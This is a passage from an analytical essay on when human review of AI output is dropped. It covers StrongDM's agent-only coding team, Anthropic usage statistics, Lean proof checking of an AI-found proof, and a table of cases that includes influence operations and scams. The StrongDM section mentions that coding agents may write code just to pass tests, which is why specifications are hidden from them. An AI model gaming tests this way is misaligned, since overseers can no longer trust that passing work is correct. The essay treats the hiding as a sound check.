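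A few teams have deliberately dropped human review. In February 2026 StrongDM, an American company whose software controls access to other companies' systems, described a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team writes descriptions of what users should be able to do and hides them from the coding agents, so that the agents can't write code just to pass the test. It then runs the finished software against imitations of services such as Slack. Errors matter in this kind of software because a fault could let an intruder into a customer's network. StrongDM replaced human reviewers with automated checks, as the rival explanation predicts, but one small team doesn't show what the industry as a whole is doing.

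### Handing over a task and skipping the review

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, offers a rough comparison between kinds of work. It sorts conversations into *automation* and *augmentation*. In automation, the user hands over a whole task, or passes error messages back until the model gets it right. In augmentation, the user works on a draft with the model, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the January 2026 edition, 45% of conversations in the Claude app were automation and 52% were augmentation. Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate far more, with 77% of their use classed as automation in the September 2025 edition.

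Early data suggest that people delegate code more readily than marketing copy, the opposite of what we would expect if tolerance for errors decided what they delegate. In March 2025 Anthropic found that the tasks of copywriters and editors involved the most back-and-forth over drafts, whereas people tended to hand over whole translations. A month later it found that 79% of conversations in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, were automation, compared with 49% of coding conversations in the ordinary app. These figures are for much weaker models than today's, and copywriters who use a chat window are not the people who connect a model to an advertising system. Businesses that connected Claude to their software used it for marketing material in about 5% of cases, and nearly all tasks done through such connections were mostly automated.

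None of this measures human checks, because Anthropic can't see what happens after a conversation ends. Someone may request a press release in one message, which counts as full delegation, and then send it to three managers and a lawyer. Someone else may spend an hour improving an advert with Claude and then let Meta's software rewrite the headline. In programming, a person who pastes in an error message is often just passing the compiler's output to the model, taking part in every round but possibly without reading any of the code.

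Programmers probably delegate so much because they can easily check whether the result works. Copywriters have no equivalent of a compiler, so they have to read a draft to know whether they like it. For much the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed debugging among the tasks that suit an unreliable model.

### A proof that needs no trusted reader

A mathematical proof must contain no errors, since one false step can make the whole proof worthless. Mathematics also has the most reliable automated check. People or models can write mathematical statements and their proofs in a programming language called Lean. Each step of a proof must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem by one of a small number of fixed rules. A short program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

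One example is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the proof starts with *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. The author must then give Lean a number whose double is *m* + *n*, and offers *a* + *b*. Lean checks that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) follows from the rules of arithmetic, and accepts the proof. If the author had offered *a* + *b* + 1, Lean would have rejected the proof because 2*a* + 2*b* does not equal 2(*a* + *b* + 1), however persuasive the accompanying explanation.

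The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 shows how far this can go. The conjecture, which had been open for many years, concerns functions that take *n* bits, return a value between 0 and 1, and can be written as a polynomial of degree *d*. The *influence* of a bit measures how much the function changes, on average, when that bit flips. According to the conjecture, if the function's variance is *ε*, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *ε*/*d*, however many bits there are.

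This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data *T* times is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate that probability by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

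The Quantum Insider reported that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Mathematicians will go on reading proofs like this one because they want to know why a theorem is true, but this theorem would be just as secure if no one had read its proof.

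Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose that someone writing the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in Lean accidentally allowed the "fixed power" to depend on *n*. The statement would look almost the same, but it would be easy to prove, because the influences of all the bits add up to at least the variance, so some bit must have an influence of at least *ε*/*n*. Lean would accept a proof of this old fact just as it would accept a proof of the real conjecture. A person must read the statement and the definitions behind it, and must also check that the proof adds no new assumptions, using a built-in Lean command that lists them.

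That human check takes much less work than reading the proof, because a statement and its definitions may fill a page or two even when the proof runs to thousands of lines. It is well worth the effort, since a mistake in the statement or definitions makes the proof useless.

Lean also makes a very unreliable model worth using, because nobody has to read the failed proofs. If each attempt costs $10 and one in a thousand succeeds, a finished proof costs about $10,000. Musser's propagandist, by contrast, needed about a quarter of the drafts to be usable, because a person had to read all of them.

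### Where each case falls

The table below sorts the cases by how much a mistake harms the publisher and whether a program can distinguish good outputs from bad ones. An output is good if it serves the publisher's purpose, so a false advert that sells jackets counts as good. Human checks should be missing from the top row if they disappear because mistakes do little harm to the publisher, and from the left-hand column if they disappear because a program can do the checking.

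Some placements are debatable. Software belongs on the left only when its tests are thorough. A program can check whether a cited case exists, which would put the *Mata* error on the left, but most of the newer errors in court filings concern what a real case decided. The MEK-aligned network appears twice because a mistake could harm it much more in a live conversation than in a post.

| | A program can easily tell good from bad | A program cannot easily tell |
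|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs the publisher little | Small shops' adverts selected by clicks; content-farm pages that earn money per visit; phishing and scam emails | CopyCop's rewritten news; the French agency's articles; the Bangladeshi news videos; Malaysia Pulse; the Kenyan posts; the MEK-aligned network's posts; social media accounts run by agents; the Iranian operation's comments; posts meant to bury a subject; sites written for chatbots; fake reviews |
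| A mistake costs the publisher a lot | Formal proofs; software with thorough tests and staged release | Court filings; CNET's finance articles; Russian state media; Storm-1516's staged scandals; the Malaysian dossiers; the speeches for the UN; articles pitched to outside editors; the MEK-aligned network's live conversations; factual claims by well-known brands; adverts for loans and medicines |
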